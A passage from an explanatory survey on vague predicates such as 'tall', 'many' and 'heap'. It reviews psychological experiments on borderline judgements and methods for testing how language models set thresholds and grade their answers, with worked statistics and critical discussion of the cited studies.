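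Even if we accept the human share as a target, there is an objection to reading it as uncertainty. Imagine two groups of 100 people, each split 60 to 40 over whether a man of 180 cm is tall. In the first group, everybody hesitates and would say "tall" 60% of the time. In the second, 60 people would always say "tall" and 40 never would. The two groups have the same response distribution and the same result on every measure described above, even though nobody in the second group is uncertain.

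Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a set of votes may come from several subgroups, in which case the overall distribution may represent none of them. The way researchers collect votes can also hide hesitation. The instructions for ChaosNLI told annotators to choose the best category even if they felt uncertain, and warned that they might be disqualified if their estimated accuracy was too low. A hesitant vote therefore looks the same as a firm one, and some annotators may have guessed what others would say.

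One reply is that the objection doesn't apply when the number is a forecast of what the next speaker will say, because 0.6 is then correct for both groups. Another reply is that firm disagreement can be a reason for uncertainty even if none of the people who disagree are uncertain. If competent speakers know the man's height and still split 60 to 40, then the way people use "tall" doesn't settle whether he is tall, and a model that learned the word from all of them has no obvious reason to favour either answer.

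That second reply works only if annotators disagree about what the word means. Ni and colleagues note that annotators bring different information and values to a task, and that disagreement over hate speech often follows their social and cultural backgrounds. Two people may agree about what "hateful" means but disagree about how much harm a post does, and their disagreement isn't evidence that the post is a borderline case of "hateful".

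The best response is to ask the same people twice. Suppose each person has their own probability of saying "tall", and these average out at *p*. If people answer independently on the two occasions, rather than remembering what they said before, the share who change their verdict should be

2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2*V*,

where *V* is the variance of those personal probabilities across the group. In the group where everyone hesitates equally, *V* is 0 and 48% of people change. In the group with fixed opinions, *V* is 0.24 and nobody does. If 20% changed, *V* would be 0.14, so more than half of the total variance of 0.24 would come from differences between people. A model that imitated those people one at a time should then change its verdict on 20% of repeats on average, while a model that imitated a new person on each run should change it on 48%.

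## How people judge borderline cases

Language models learned words such as "tall" from text that people wrote, so it would be unfair to fault a model for variation that competent speakers also show. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) measured this variation by asking 30 Princeton students the same questions in two sessions. The students decided whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, for example whether an apple is a fruit. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category.

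The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical members of a category, such as chairs as furniture, and about unrelated things, such as cucumbers as furniture. They disagreed with one another about things of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers about them between sessions. In one category, only 2% of the answers about each of the two most typical items went against the majority, compared with 47% for two items further down the list.

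James Hampton also found no obvious break between members and non-members of a category. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that people only just accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges.

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members. That conclusion fits a degree theory, but an epistemicist can accept the same data, because someone unsure which side of a hidden boundary bookends fall on may well guess differently on another day. The changes of mind do rule out the explanation that everybody has a fixed opinion and votes split only because people disagree with each other.

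### Where people put the boundary

Researchers can also ask people directly where a word starts to apply. Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999) did this in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, with 652 students at Italian universities. Some students gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and others gave the greatest height that makes it false. Other questions covered words such as "old", "poor" and "long" (for a film).

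If borderline men are neither tall nor not tall, the height the first group gave for "true" should be greater than the height the second group gave for "false", with the borderline men in between. If borderline men are both tall and not tall, as subvaluationists say, the two ranges should overlap. The students' answers left gaps. In one study, the average height was 179.6 cm for "true" and 164.1 cm for "false".

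Bonini and colleagues, who included Timothy Williamson, took this result to support epistemicism, although it looks like evidence for truth-value gaps. They proposed that people treat "tall" as having a boundary they can't locate, and would rather wrongly withhold the word than wrongly apply it. Both groups would therefore give answers a safe distance from the boundary.

To test this, they asked 85 students about quantities with a precise but unfamiliar value, such as the average height of 30-year-old Italians. Here too there was a gap between the smallest height for a man "at least of average height" (171.5 cm) and the greatest height for a man "not as tall as average" (150.5 cm).

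Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, reply that the students may have understood "average height" loosely, as we do when we describe a stranger. The instructions encouraged this by calling a man of average height "not too tall and not too short". If the students did understand it loosely, the similar gaps could just as well show that people treat "average height" as vague.

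They also found an ambiguity in the question. The students were asked for the smallest height that makes a man tall, but they wrote their answer into a sentence saying that a man is tall *if* he is at least that height. Someone who thinks tallness begins at 170 cm could truthfully write 180 or 200.

Serchuk and colleagues asked some Canadian students the original questions and asked others an unambiguous version. The table gives the average answers for "true", then for "false".

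| Word | Italian students, original question | Canadian students, original question | Canadian students, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tall" (cm) | 179.6 / 164.1 | 182.5 / 177.3 | 166.9 / 173.5 |
| "Old" (years) | 76.6 / 62.3 | 58.6 / 52.3 | 38.7 / 43.7 |
| "Long" (minutes) | 165 / 122 | 144 / 124 | 99 / 107 |

The rewording removed every gap. For "tall" it produced a statistically significant overlap, which would support subvaluationism on the original reasoning. Serchuk and colleagues rightly do not draw that conclusion. The standard deviation of the reworded "false" answers for "tall" was 68 cm, so at least one student must have written a height below about 106 cm or above about 241 cm.

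Some students left the questions blank or wrote that they were absurd. This was reasonable, because asking for the smallest height at which a man is tall assumes that there is one. Even epistemicists, who think there is such a height, should refuse to name it, because they hold that nobody knows what it is.

Bonini and colleagues also objected to truth-value gaps because they saw no introspective evidence for a sharp line around the borderline cases. *The Psychology of Vagueness* (Alxatib and Pelletier, 2011) points out that nobody can find epistemicism's sharp boundary by introspection either.

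### When "yes" and "no" are not the only options

Serchuk and colleagues also gave 350 students at the University of Calgary six verdicts to choose from. Half read that Susan was somewhere between women who are clearly rich and women who are clearly not. The other half read a similar description using "heavy". The table combines the two groups and gives the percentage choosing each verdict.

| Verdict | "Susan is rich" | "Susan is not rich" | "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" | "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" |
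|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8 | 16 | 32 | 19 |
| False | 20 | 15 | 39 | 56 |
| Not true, but also not false | 30 | 28 | 10 | 8 |
| Partially true and partially false | 22 | 23 | 10 | 9 |
| Both true and false | 9 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| True or false, but I don't know which | 12 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

No theory of vagueness explains students' judgements of "Susan is rich" well. The most popular answer was the one that fits a truth-value gap, but only 30% of students chose it, and 12% chose the epistemicist's answer. Plain "true" or "false" drew 28%, so a question that allows only those two answers would force most of these students to give one they would not have picked.

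More students called "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" false than true, although both epistemicists and supervaluationists hold that it is true. Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, had suggested that people confuse such sentences with "either she is definitely rich or she is definitely not rich", which is false of a borderline case.

Serchuk and colleagues tested a general version of this idea by asking the same students about "Susan is definitely rich". For that sentence, 73% said "false", compared with 20% for "Susan is rich", so people don't usually treat the two alike. People could still confuse them inside an "either … or" sentence, which this comparison didn't test.

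The students' answers also depended on how a sentence expressed negation. Only 16% said that "Susan is not rich" was true, but 36% said so of "It is not the case that Susan is rich". More than half gave the two sentences different verdicts. Some philosophers expect a difference because they think the longer sentence means only that "Susan is rich" isn't true, which would make it true of a borderline case. But most students didn't call it true. If the two sentences are paraphrases, most of these students were inconsistent.

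### Accepting "tall and not tall"

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, calls a sentence such as "Jackie is rich and Jackie isn't rich" a "borderline contradiction" when Jackie is a borderline case. Many people accept sentences of this form even though they are contradictions in ordinary logic, and they do so most readily when the case is borderline.

Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up. The men's heights ranged from 5 ft 4 in to 6 ft 6 in (163 to 198 cm), and they didn't stand in order of height. The students judged four sentences about each man, in random order. These were their answers about the man of 5 ft 11 in (180 cm), in percentages:

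| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46 | 45 | 9 |
| He is not tall | 25 | 67 | 8 |
| He is tall and not tall | 45 | 41 | 14 |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 54 | 42 | 4 |

When judging a man of borderline height, more students rejected "he is tall" (45%) than accepted "he is not tall" (25%), and more rejected "he is not tall" (67%) than accepted "he is tall" (46%). Supporters of truth-value gaps, who hold that borderline statements are neither true nor false, expect this because on their view one can deny that the man is tall without asserting that he is not tall.

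An epistemicist might say that the students rejected whatever they weren't sure of out of caution. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that "can't tell" would have been an even safer answer, but few students chose it. A referee objected that answering "can't tell" can feel like giving up. Alxatib and Pelletier's better reply is that cautious students should also have rejected "he is tall and not tall", but almost half of the students accepted it.

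One explanation of the results combines a theory of sharpenings, which are ways of making a vague word precise, with a theory of how listeners choose between readings. Suppose "tall" has only two acceptable sharpenings, starting at 178 cm and 182 cm, and a man is 180 cm. On this explanation, listeners normally choose the more informative reading, on which a sentence is true only if it is true on every sharpening. "He is tall" is then false because he is under 182 cm, and "he is not tall" is false because he is over 178 cm.

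On the supervaluationist reading, a sentence is true only if it is true on every sharpening, meaning every way of making "tall" precise. "He is tall and not tall" could never be true on that reading, so listeners look for one that makes it worth saying. They settle on "tall on some sharpenings and not tall on others", which is true of a man who is a borderline case. Their interpretations therefore follow supervaluationism for simple sentences such as "he is tall" and subvaluationism for the contradiction.

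The account perfectly fits the answers of 11 students, who said that "tall" and "not tall" were both false of the man but "tall and not tall" was true. But 19 of the 34 students who accepted the contradiction judged one of its halves true and the other false. Their answers are harder to explain, because the more informative reading should make both halves false.

Students in the other experiment were much less willing to accept contradictions. Only 19% called "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" true, and another 6% called it both true and false. Serchuk and colleagues suggest that the context may matter, because their students read that Susan was a borderline case, while Alxatib and Pelletier's students saw a man in a picture. They also complain that Alxatib and Pelletier report few significance tests. Serchuk and colleagues' students also had six verdicts to choose from instead of three,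 so they had other ways to express an in-between judgement.

These answers probably don't reveal what "tall" means. Of the 76 students who saw the line-up, 22 accepted both "he is tall and not tall" and "he is neither tall nor not tall". Taken literally, the first sentence means that both descriptions fit him and the second means that neither does. The simplest explanation is that these students took both sentences to mean that he is somewhere in between. If so, their answers show that they recognised a borderline case, but not whether "he is tall" is both true and false or neither.

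The share of students who called the contradiction true fell from 19% to 7% when "Susan is not rich" was changed to "it is not the case that Susan is rich". This is further evidence that "rich and not rich" is partly an idiom, though a difference in meaning between the two negations might also explain the drop.

The answer options can also affect how people understand the question. Alxatib and Pelletier warn that when an option such as "other" is available, some people may take "true" to mean "completely true" and use it only when a giant is called tall.

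### Neighbouring cases and the direction of the series

In a forced march along a sorites series, a verdict may depend on which cases came before. Suppose people judge a row of colours from blue to green, and then from green to blue. In hysteresis, they keep their first label for longer than they otherwise would, so they call some of the middle colours "blue" when coming from the blue end and "green" when coming from the green end. In enhanced contrast, they give up their first label early, so the verdicts on those colours are reversed.

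Raffman's contextualism predicts hysteresis, and her experiments with colours found it. Only the order of the colours changed, so speakers' recent judgements must have influenced where they drew the line.

Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley, in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for the same effect with coloured squares between green and blue and between yellow and orange. They mainly found enhanced contrast, both when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no.

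The threshold shifts with the order of the colours, but these experiments found shifts in opposite directions. A contextualist can accept a shift in either direction, although enhanced contrast fits poorly with the specific prediction that people hold on to a label. An epistemicist can say that the order affects people's guesses about a fixed boundary.

Showing all the cases at once removes the effect of order but not the influence of neighbouring cases. Huang (2012), in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, asked Cambridge students to pick out, for example, the withered leaves from a set of pictures. In the first experiment, 40 students each saw sets of seven pictures in shuffled order. Each set had three clear cases, one borderline case and three clear non-cases. Neighbouring items in the underlying series differed by ten units of colour or shape for half of the students and by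 five for the rest.

Adding an item between the nearest clear case and the borderline case made little difference to the overall drop in the share of people who applied the word. With steps of ten units, the share fell from 76% at the nearest clear case to 29% at the borderline case. With steps of five, it fell from 88% to 61% to 38% over the same ten units. In both versions, fewer than 7% applied the word to any of the clear non-cases. If people followed tolerance, the principle that tiny differences don't matter, more of them should have kept applying the word past the borderline case when the steps were smaller.

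Huang goes too far in concluding that the sorites paradox is a pseudo-problem for the actual use of vague words. The paradox is that each step seems compelling even though we reject the conclusion, and nobody doubted that people stop applying the word somewhere. Students might also have followed tolerance for longer if they had been made to judge the items one at a time. Huang considered that design but worried that people would forget the earlier items and stop comparing them.

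A second experiment, with 60 other students, tested whether the surrounding items affect how people judge a borderline case. Students applied the word to the borderline item in 32% of answers when it lay closer to the clear non-cases, and in 47% when the same item lay closer to the clear cases. The difference across the three versions of the test was statistically significant (p = 0.037).

Huang takes this to support theories in which context plays a role in how people use vague words. But the effect was an average over six words, and some showed no sign of it. For example, about 60 to 65% of students called the borderline candle "long" regardless of the items around it.

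### How much people vary and what stays orderly

These experiments give only a rough idea of how widely thresholds differ. The Canadian students asked in the original question when it is true to call a man tall gave an average of 182.5 cm, with a standard deviation of 5.5 cm. If their answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds were between 177 and 188 cm. Some of that spread may reflect caution, because the ambiguous question allowed students to give a safe figure.

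Thresholds for "old" had a standard deviation of about 11 years, and the Italian average was 18 years higher than the Canadian one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people's own height partly influences whom they call tall, and that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will differ over who is old.

A model that switches from "yes" to "no" at 178 or 187 cm is therefore within the range of ordinary speakers. A sharp switch isn't a sign of incompetence either, since Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

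Individuals also change their minds, often about borderline cases and rarely about clear ones. *Vague judgment* (2017) proposes that people represent a magnitude such as height with some noise and compare it with a criterion of their own. The noise could explain why one person gives different verdicts on the same case, and differences between criteria could explain why people disagree. A model that is given the height as a number doesn't have to estimate it by eye, so any variation in its verdicts must have another source.

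Verdicts on clear cases are much more stable than verdicts on borderline cases. In the line-up, 99% of students said that the tallest man was tall, and 99% said it was false that the shortest man was tall. Verdicts between the extremes are also fairly orderly. Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that the probability of people saying a thing belonged to a category closely followed how typical it was of that category.

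There were systematic exceptions to the link between typicality and judged membership. In one category, people usually rejected an item with a typicality rating of 8.0 out of 10 but usually accepted one rated 7.4. Hampton attributes such exceptions partly to unfamiliar items and to associations that make an item seem typical without making it a member.

A rising curve for a group doesn't show that each person in it is consistent. In Huang's first experiment, 15 of 20 students counted one piece of chocolate as dark, but only 13 counted a clearer case as dark. At least two students must therefore have accepted the less clear case and rejected the clearer one. They were comparing shades by eye in a shuffled set, so they may have misjudged the colours. A similar misperception can't explain why a model calls a 180 cm man tall but a 185 cm man not tall when the question states both heights.

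## Tests that move a case along a graded scale

As the men in a sorites series get shorter, the share of people who call them tall falls gradually. A researcher can test whether a language model's answers also change gradually by asking it about each height and plotting the probability of "yes" against height.

### Fitting a curve to the answers

Suppose she asks "Is a man of 160 cm tall?" and repeats the question for every centimetre up to 200 cm. She starts a new conversation each time, because earlier cases can influence later verdicts, as they do with people. At each height she records the probability of "yes", which may be a token probability or a sampled frequency. Then she looks for the values of *m* and *s* that make this curve fit her data best:

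P("yes" | *x*) = Φ((*x* − *m*) / *s*),

where *x* is the height and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold *m* is the height at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The spread *s* measures how gradually the answers change.

If *m* is 178 cm and *s* is 4 cm, a man of 180 cm is half a spread above the threshold, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69. The same curve gives 0.16 at 174 cm, 0.84 at 182 cm and 0.999 at 190 cm. Two points are enough to recover *m* and *s*. If the curve describes a model that gives 0.16 at 174 cm and 0.84 at 182 cm, the model's threshold must be halfway between those heights and its spread must be 4 cm. The other heights test whether the curve fits. Some researchers use a logistic curve instead, 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *m*))), which has almost the same shape when *k* is about 1.7 / *s*.

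The steps have to be small compared with the spread. A model with a threshold of 178 cm and a spread of 1 cm would give "yes" a probability of 0.001 at 175 cm and 0.98 at 180 cm. A researcher who asked only about those two heights could hardly distinguish it from a model with an exact cutoff somewhere in between.

Averaging can also make abrupt answers look gradual. For example, a model might have an exact cutoff for each of five wordings of the question, at 172, 175, 178, 181 and 184 cm. Its average answer across the wordings would climb from 0 to 1 in five steps, and a smooth curve with a threshold of 178 cm and a spread of about 4 cm would fit that average quite well. Researchers should therefore fit a separate curve to each wording before averaging.

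The formula also assumes that "yes" has a probability near 0 at one end of the scale and near 1 at the other, which isn't true of every model. An informal experiment from November 2025 tested several open models on the word "heap", using piles of 1 to 100 million grains of sand. The experimenter read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each pile. Asking the models directly didn't work, because their answers followed the way the question was framed. With some example answers in the prompt, Mistral and DeepSeek models produced S-shaped curves, but Llama-3-8B's probability of "yes" stayed between about 0.35 and 0.55 over almost the whole range.

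The experimenter thought Llama's result was the most philosophically honest, which seems too generous. Ten grains are clearly not a heap, and a pile of ten million clearly is. A model that is about equally unsure of both is not identifying borderline cases, because it doesn't distinguish even the clear ones.

### Where models put the threshold for "many"

The word "many" is convenient for such tests because a researcher can state all the relevant numbers in the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, asked, for example, whether many balls are yellow if 234 out of 500 are yellow. They did the same for "few" and for two exact expressions, "more than half" and "less than half", with totals from 10 to 1,000. They tested 400 people, excluding 38 who failed attention checks, and 15 models, including GPT-4o and open models of 7 to 72 billion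 parameters. They defined the human threshold for "many" as the lowest proportion at which most people said "yes".

Models learn words from the way people use them, so one might expect them to be good at vague words and worse at exact ones. Zhang and colleagues report the opposite, that the models' thresholds were closer to people's for the exact expressions. However, their own breakdown by type of model supports this only for the GPT models. These are the average gaps between the models' thresholds and people's, as proportions of the total:

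| Models | "Many" | "More than half" | "Few" | "Less than half" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Open models, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Open models, base | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The open models were further from people on the exact expressions. The paper's text describes the GPT models as consistently the closest to people, but in the table they were the furthest away for "few". Either the text or the table may be wrong, so the headline result is not safe to rely on.

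Zhang and colleagues also found that people's threshold for "many" was roughly the same proportion whatever the total. For 13 of the 15 models, the threshold fell as the total rose, and for 11 of them it fell faster than people's did. They suggest that the models may be using a fixed number instead of a proportion. If a model counts 100 of anything as many, its threshold is 50% when there are 200 balls and 10% when there are 1,000.

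In English, "many" can correctly describe a large number that is a small proportion of the total. Many residents of a city can complain about the buses even if 98% of them don't. The questions stated the total to suggest a proportion, and people picked up on this better than the models did. So some of the gap between models and people may concern whether "many" refers to a count or a proportion, rather than where on an agreed scale it begins to apply. A test that used only totals of 500 could not have shown this, because it would have produced just one threshold for each model.

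*VAQUUM* used photographs instead of stated numbers. 203 people used a slider to rate how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects. The average ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, and those for "few" and "a few" fell. Five vision-language models from 2023–24 then judged the same statements in up to three ways.

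The researchers first measured the probability each model assigned to each statement as a description of the amount. For two LLaVA models, these probabilities followed the human ratings moderately well, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.52 for "many". InstructBLIP and Molmo didn't distinguish between the quantity words. When the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 100 instead, the three models with usable answers mostly gave values at one end of the scale or the other. Averaged over many photographs, their ratings for "many" still rose with the number of objects. This is the averaging problem again, since the smooth rise came from individual answers that were nearly all-or-nothing.

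In a multiple-choice version, Molmo did distinguish between the words, and its correlation with people for "many" rose from −0.17 to 0.28. The ratings for "some" also changed with the method. The LLaVA models rated "There are some apples in the image" as accurate however many apples there were, while people found it less accurate as the number grew. The researchers suspect that a model asked to judge the sentence takes "some" to mean "at least one". A threshold curve obtained with one method of questioning a model may therefore not hold for another.

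### How gradually the answers change

Several years earlier, *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) had compared the shapes of the curves. Its questions about photographs used the words "sunny", "cloudy", "new", "old", "adult" and "young". The model was LXMERT, a small 2019 system that answers questions about images. Ten people answered each question, usually on a slider from "no" to "yes".

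The researchers ordered the photographs by their average human rating and fitted logistic curves with an adjustable threshold and steepness. The curves fitted people's ratings well but fitted the model's probabilities about as badly as they fitted random numbers, because the model nearly always gave a probability close to 0 or 1 and was sometimes confidently wrong. In one of the two sets of photographs, the model's accuracy on "sunny" was 99.7% for photographs on which all ten people agreed and 69.8% for the rest.

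The good fit for people is less impressive than it looks. Nobody had an independent measure of how sunny each photograph was, and the photographs were ordered by the same ratings that the curve was fitted to, so those ratings were bound to rise smoothly. It would have been fairer to order the photographs by half of the raters' answers and fit the curve to the other half's. But the model's extreme probabilities don't depend on the order, so that difference from people is real. It is also unsurprising, since LXMERT was trained on examples labelled only "yes" or "no".

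Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found the same tendency in three text models of that period, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They trained small classifiers on the models to tell true dictionary definitions from false ones. People rated some of the definitions as partly true, such as "a separation is the state of lacking unity", but the classifiers' probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1.

### From vague words to numbers

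Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by giving a model a vague word and recording the number it chooses. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. The model had a software tool for setting how staff divide their time among three tasks. Each instruction used one of ten words, such as "slightly" or "substantially", to describe how much more time architects should spend on innovation. Tabach ran each instruction 30 times under each set of conditions, for a total of 6,620 runs, including a few checks with exact numbers.

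When the model wasn't told how much time the architects currently spent on innovation, the ten words produced only five different median answers. With the temperature at 0, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led it to set the share at 50%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". The strongest words, "drastically" and "dramatically", gave 70%. The order was roughly right, but the model gave the same answer for several words that a speaker might have meant differently.

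Telling the model the current share changed the effect of the words. When the share started at 0% or 5%, strong words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. From 50% the difference was 5 points, and from 75% every word produced the same median, 80%. This narrowing is partly sensible, because a higher starting share leaves less room for an increase. The results at 89% are odder, because weak words led to a small increase every time, whereas "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" led to no action in all 30 runs with the temperature at 0. "Dramatically" led to no action in 29 of the 30, but "drastically" usually made the model raise the share to about 91%.

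Tabach does not call any of this an error, since no people did the same task. Many speakers may well treat "slightly" and "marginally" as interchangeable. No instruction simply asked for "more" time, so 50% might be the model's usual response to any request for an increase. Choosing a number is also a different task from saying whether a word applies.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the newest model in any of the graded tests described here. Frontier models have changed a great deal since, and results from these older and smaller models may not carry over to them.

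### Two cases and one threshold

A fitted curve gives the probability that each man is tall. If the curve describes uncertainty about a single cutoff, it also determines the probability that two men are both tall. On the earlier curve, with *m* = 178 cm and *s* = 4 cm, a man of 176 cm is tall with probability 0.31 and a man of 180 cm with probability 0.69. The probability that both are tall is 0.31, because any cutoff low enough for the shorter man is also low enough for the taller one. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.21, which would be right only if each man had his own independent cutoff.

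Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, tested predictions like this on 295 people but did not test language models. Each participant saw measurements of eight items, such as the heights of eight students, and rated how well a word applied to each. They then rated sentences about several of the items together, such as the claim that all the students in a group are tall.

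The researchers compared three rules for predicting a person's rating of a sentence from their ratings of its parts. Suppose someone rates "tall" at 0.8 for student A and 0.6 for student B. For "A and B are tall", taking the lower rating gives 0.6, multiplying the two ratings gives 0.48, and adding them and subtracting 1 gives 0.4. Taking the lower rating gave the best predictions for borderline sentences overall. On some kinds of sentence, the other two rules did worse than always guessing 0.5.

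Cremers and Kalvelyte point out that this result fits both the degree theorist's usual rule for conjunctions and an epistemicist's single unknown cutoff. The two theories still differ on sentences like MacFarlane's "Tim is tall and Tek is not", which no cutoff could make true if Tek is taller.

The same questions could easily be added to any threshold test on a model. Once researchers have the model's probabilities that each of two men is tall, they could ask it for the probability that both are. An answer near the product of the two separate probabilities would suggest that the model isn't applying one threshold to both men, even if its separate answers fit a curve closely.

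### Words without a measured scale

Membership in a category such as furniture can't be measured in centimetres, so psychologists have used typicality as the scale, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did with their students. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from that study and two older ones, and examined more than 40 models of 0.3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, rather than asking the models questions.

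Groups of items with similar embeddings matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at the best point in their processing. If a model also represents typicality, its embedding of "bird" should be closer to "robin" than to a less typical bird. For most text-generating models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15. For BERT, a much older and smaller model, it was 0.38.

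Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss their inner structure. For vague predicates, "boundaries" is a little misleading, because sorting chairs with furniture and oranges with fruit doesn't require deciding whether bookends are furniture, which is the hard part. The weak correlations show that a simple comparison of two word embeddings would be a poor substitute for human typicality ratings when a researcher needs to arrange items in order. They don't show that the models would rate typicality badly if asked, since a model can use information in its later processing that this comparison doesn't pick up.

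### Different thresholds or different rankings

Two judges may disagree because they rank the cases differently, or because they rank them in the same order but set different thresholds. Moving one judge's threshold can resolve only the second kind of disagreement.

Suppose two raters decide which cases to flag. Let *a* be the share of cases that only rater A flags and *b* the share that only rater B flags. They disagree on *a* + *b* of the cases, and the rates at which they flag cases differ by |*a* − *b*|. It follows that

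disagreement = |rate of A − rate of B| + 2 × min(*a*, *b*).

If A flags 40% of cases, B flags 25% and they disagree on 25%, then A alone flags 20% and B alone flags 5%. The difference between their rates makes at least 15 points of disagreement unavoidable, and the other 10 points are excess.

If both raters ranked the cases the same way and each flagged every case above a fixed threshold, the more lenient rater would flag every case the stricter one flagged, and there would be no excess. Any excess therefore means that their rankings differ or that their verdicts are partly random.

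Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, applied this identity to 189 interviews. The 880 "raters" were combinations of 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules. Each rater estimated the interviewee's score on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24, and flagged anyone it put at 10 or more. The interviewees had filled in the questionnaire themselves, so the estimates could be compared with their own scores.

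Lin measured how well a rater ranked people by depression as the chance that it would give a higher score to a random person above the questionnaire's threshold than to a random person below it. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, in typical configurations, were almost equal on this measure, at 0.81 and 0.80. Yet Qwen would flag 24 of every 100 people and Mistral 80, so the two models differed widely on how depressed someone had to be to be flagged.

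Among the 540 raters that scored at least 0.70, two drawn at random disagreed about 40% of people on average. Different flagging rates made 38 points of that disagreement unavoidable, and only 2.3 points were excess. A small excess doesn't show that the raters ranked people in nearly the same order. For example, if rater A flags 90% of people and rater B independently flags 10%, they will disagree about 82% of people. Their flagging rates make 80 points of that unavoidable, so the excess is only 2 points even though their rankings are unrelated.

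Making every rater flag the same number of people avoids this problem, because any remaining disagreement must then come from how they rank people. When Lin did this, setting the number to match the questionnaire results, two raters still disagreed about 18% of people, and 30% of the people each rater flagged were not flagged by the other. So most of the original disagreement came from thresholds, but the raters also disagreed considerably about ranking.

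Changes that ought not to matter could affect both the share of people flagged and how people were ranked. In one format, the letters A to D stood for how often a person had a symptom. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", moved the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. It also changed 21% of decisions when the number flagged was held constant, so it must have altered the ranking.

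Lin used the questionnaire scores of 40 people to reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged roughly the right share. On the remaining people, disagreement fell from 40% to 20% and accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, about as much as one would expect. Results were similar on a separate set of 86 interviews.

This study only resembles a test of vagueness, because the questionnaire has an exact cutoff and the models had to guess a person's answers from a conversation. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about the facts. Raters also disagreed about people who reported few or no symptoms as much as about anyone else, whereas people hardly disagree about clear cases of "tall" or "furniture". The models were fairly small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without written reasoning. The method can still be applied directly to vague predicates. If two models differ over which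 men are tall, a researcher can make each of them pick the 30 tallest-sounding descriptions out of 100 and see whether they still differ.

### Whether a good judge must be orderly

All these tests treat it as a fault if a model says that one man is tall and that a taller man is not. So do the standard versions of the four main theories of vagueness. Watson (2026) disagrees in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, arguing from within epistemicism.

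Epistemicists hold that every man is either tall or not tall, so some tall man must be only very slightly taller than some man who isn't. Most of them infer that there is one exact boundary, with all the tall men above it. Watson points out that this doesn't follow, because the tall and not-tall heights could be mixed together throughout the borderline region.

His illustration is a wall that fades from black on the left to white on the right, printed by an old dot-matrix printer. From a distance the middle looks grey. Up close, every dot on the wall is either black or white, but in the middle some white dots are to the left of black ones, so no line separates the two colours. If heights are like this, a man of 179.8 cm could be tall even though a man of 180.1 cm is not.

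Watson argues that a word's meaning depends on how people use it. People use vague words chaotically in borderline cases, so we should expect the meanings of those words to be chaotic there too. He imagines a jury of ideally competent speakers that considers every possible use of a word. A statement is false if all the jurors agree that it is false, and true otherwise. Their verdicts would be predictable in clear cases and erratic in borderline ones.

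Under the current jury rule, jurors judging a squarely borderline man might well fail to agree that "he is tall" is false, and also fail to agree that "he is not tall" is false. Both statements would then be true, which an epistemicist can't accept. The use of "tall" also involves more than separate verdicts on separate men. A competent speaker who sees two men side by side will not call the shorter one tall and the taller one not tall. If meaning depends on use, that habit ought to count as well.

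His argument is more plausible for words that depend on several things. Whether a man is bald depends on how his hair is arranged as well as how much he has, so one man can be bald while another with less hair is not. Something similar must be true of "vehicle". A model whose answers seem disorderly along one dimension may be responding sensibly to another, unless the question fixes everything else.

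Even if Watson is right about "tall", his view does little to excuse a model whose verdicts are disorderly. On his view, nobody can know which borderline heights count as tall, so a model whose verdicts switched back and forth as height increased would match the truth only by luck. But the proportion of heights that count as tall rises steadily, from few near the bottom of the borderline region to most near the top. A model's confidence should therefore still rise with height, and its verdicts on clear cases should be orderly too.

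This suggests testing the order of a model's probabilities rather than the order of its individual verdicts. There is also a statistical reason to do so, which doesn't depend on the philosophy. Suppose a model follows the curve with *m* = 178 cm and *s* = 4 cm exactly, and is asked once about a man of 179 cm and once about a man of 180 cm. The probability that it says "yes" to the shorter man and "no" to the taller one is 0.60 × 0.31, or about 19%. For men of 170 and 190 cm, the same reversal would happen about three times in 100,000.

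## Tests that let a model answer "neither"

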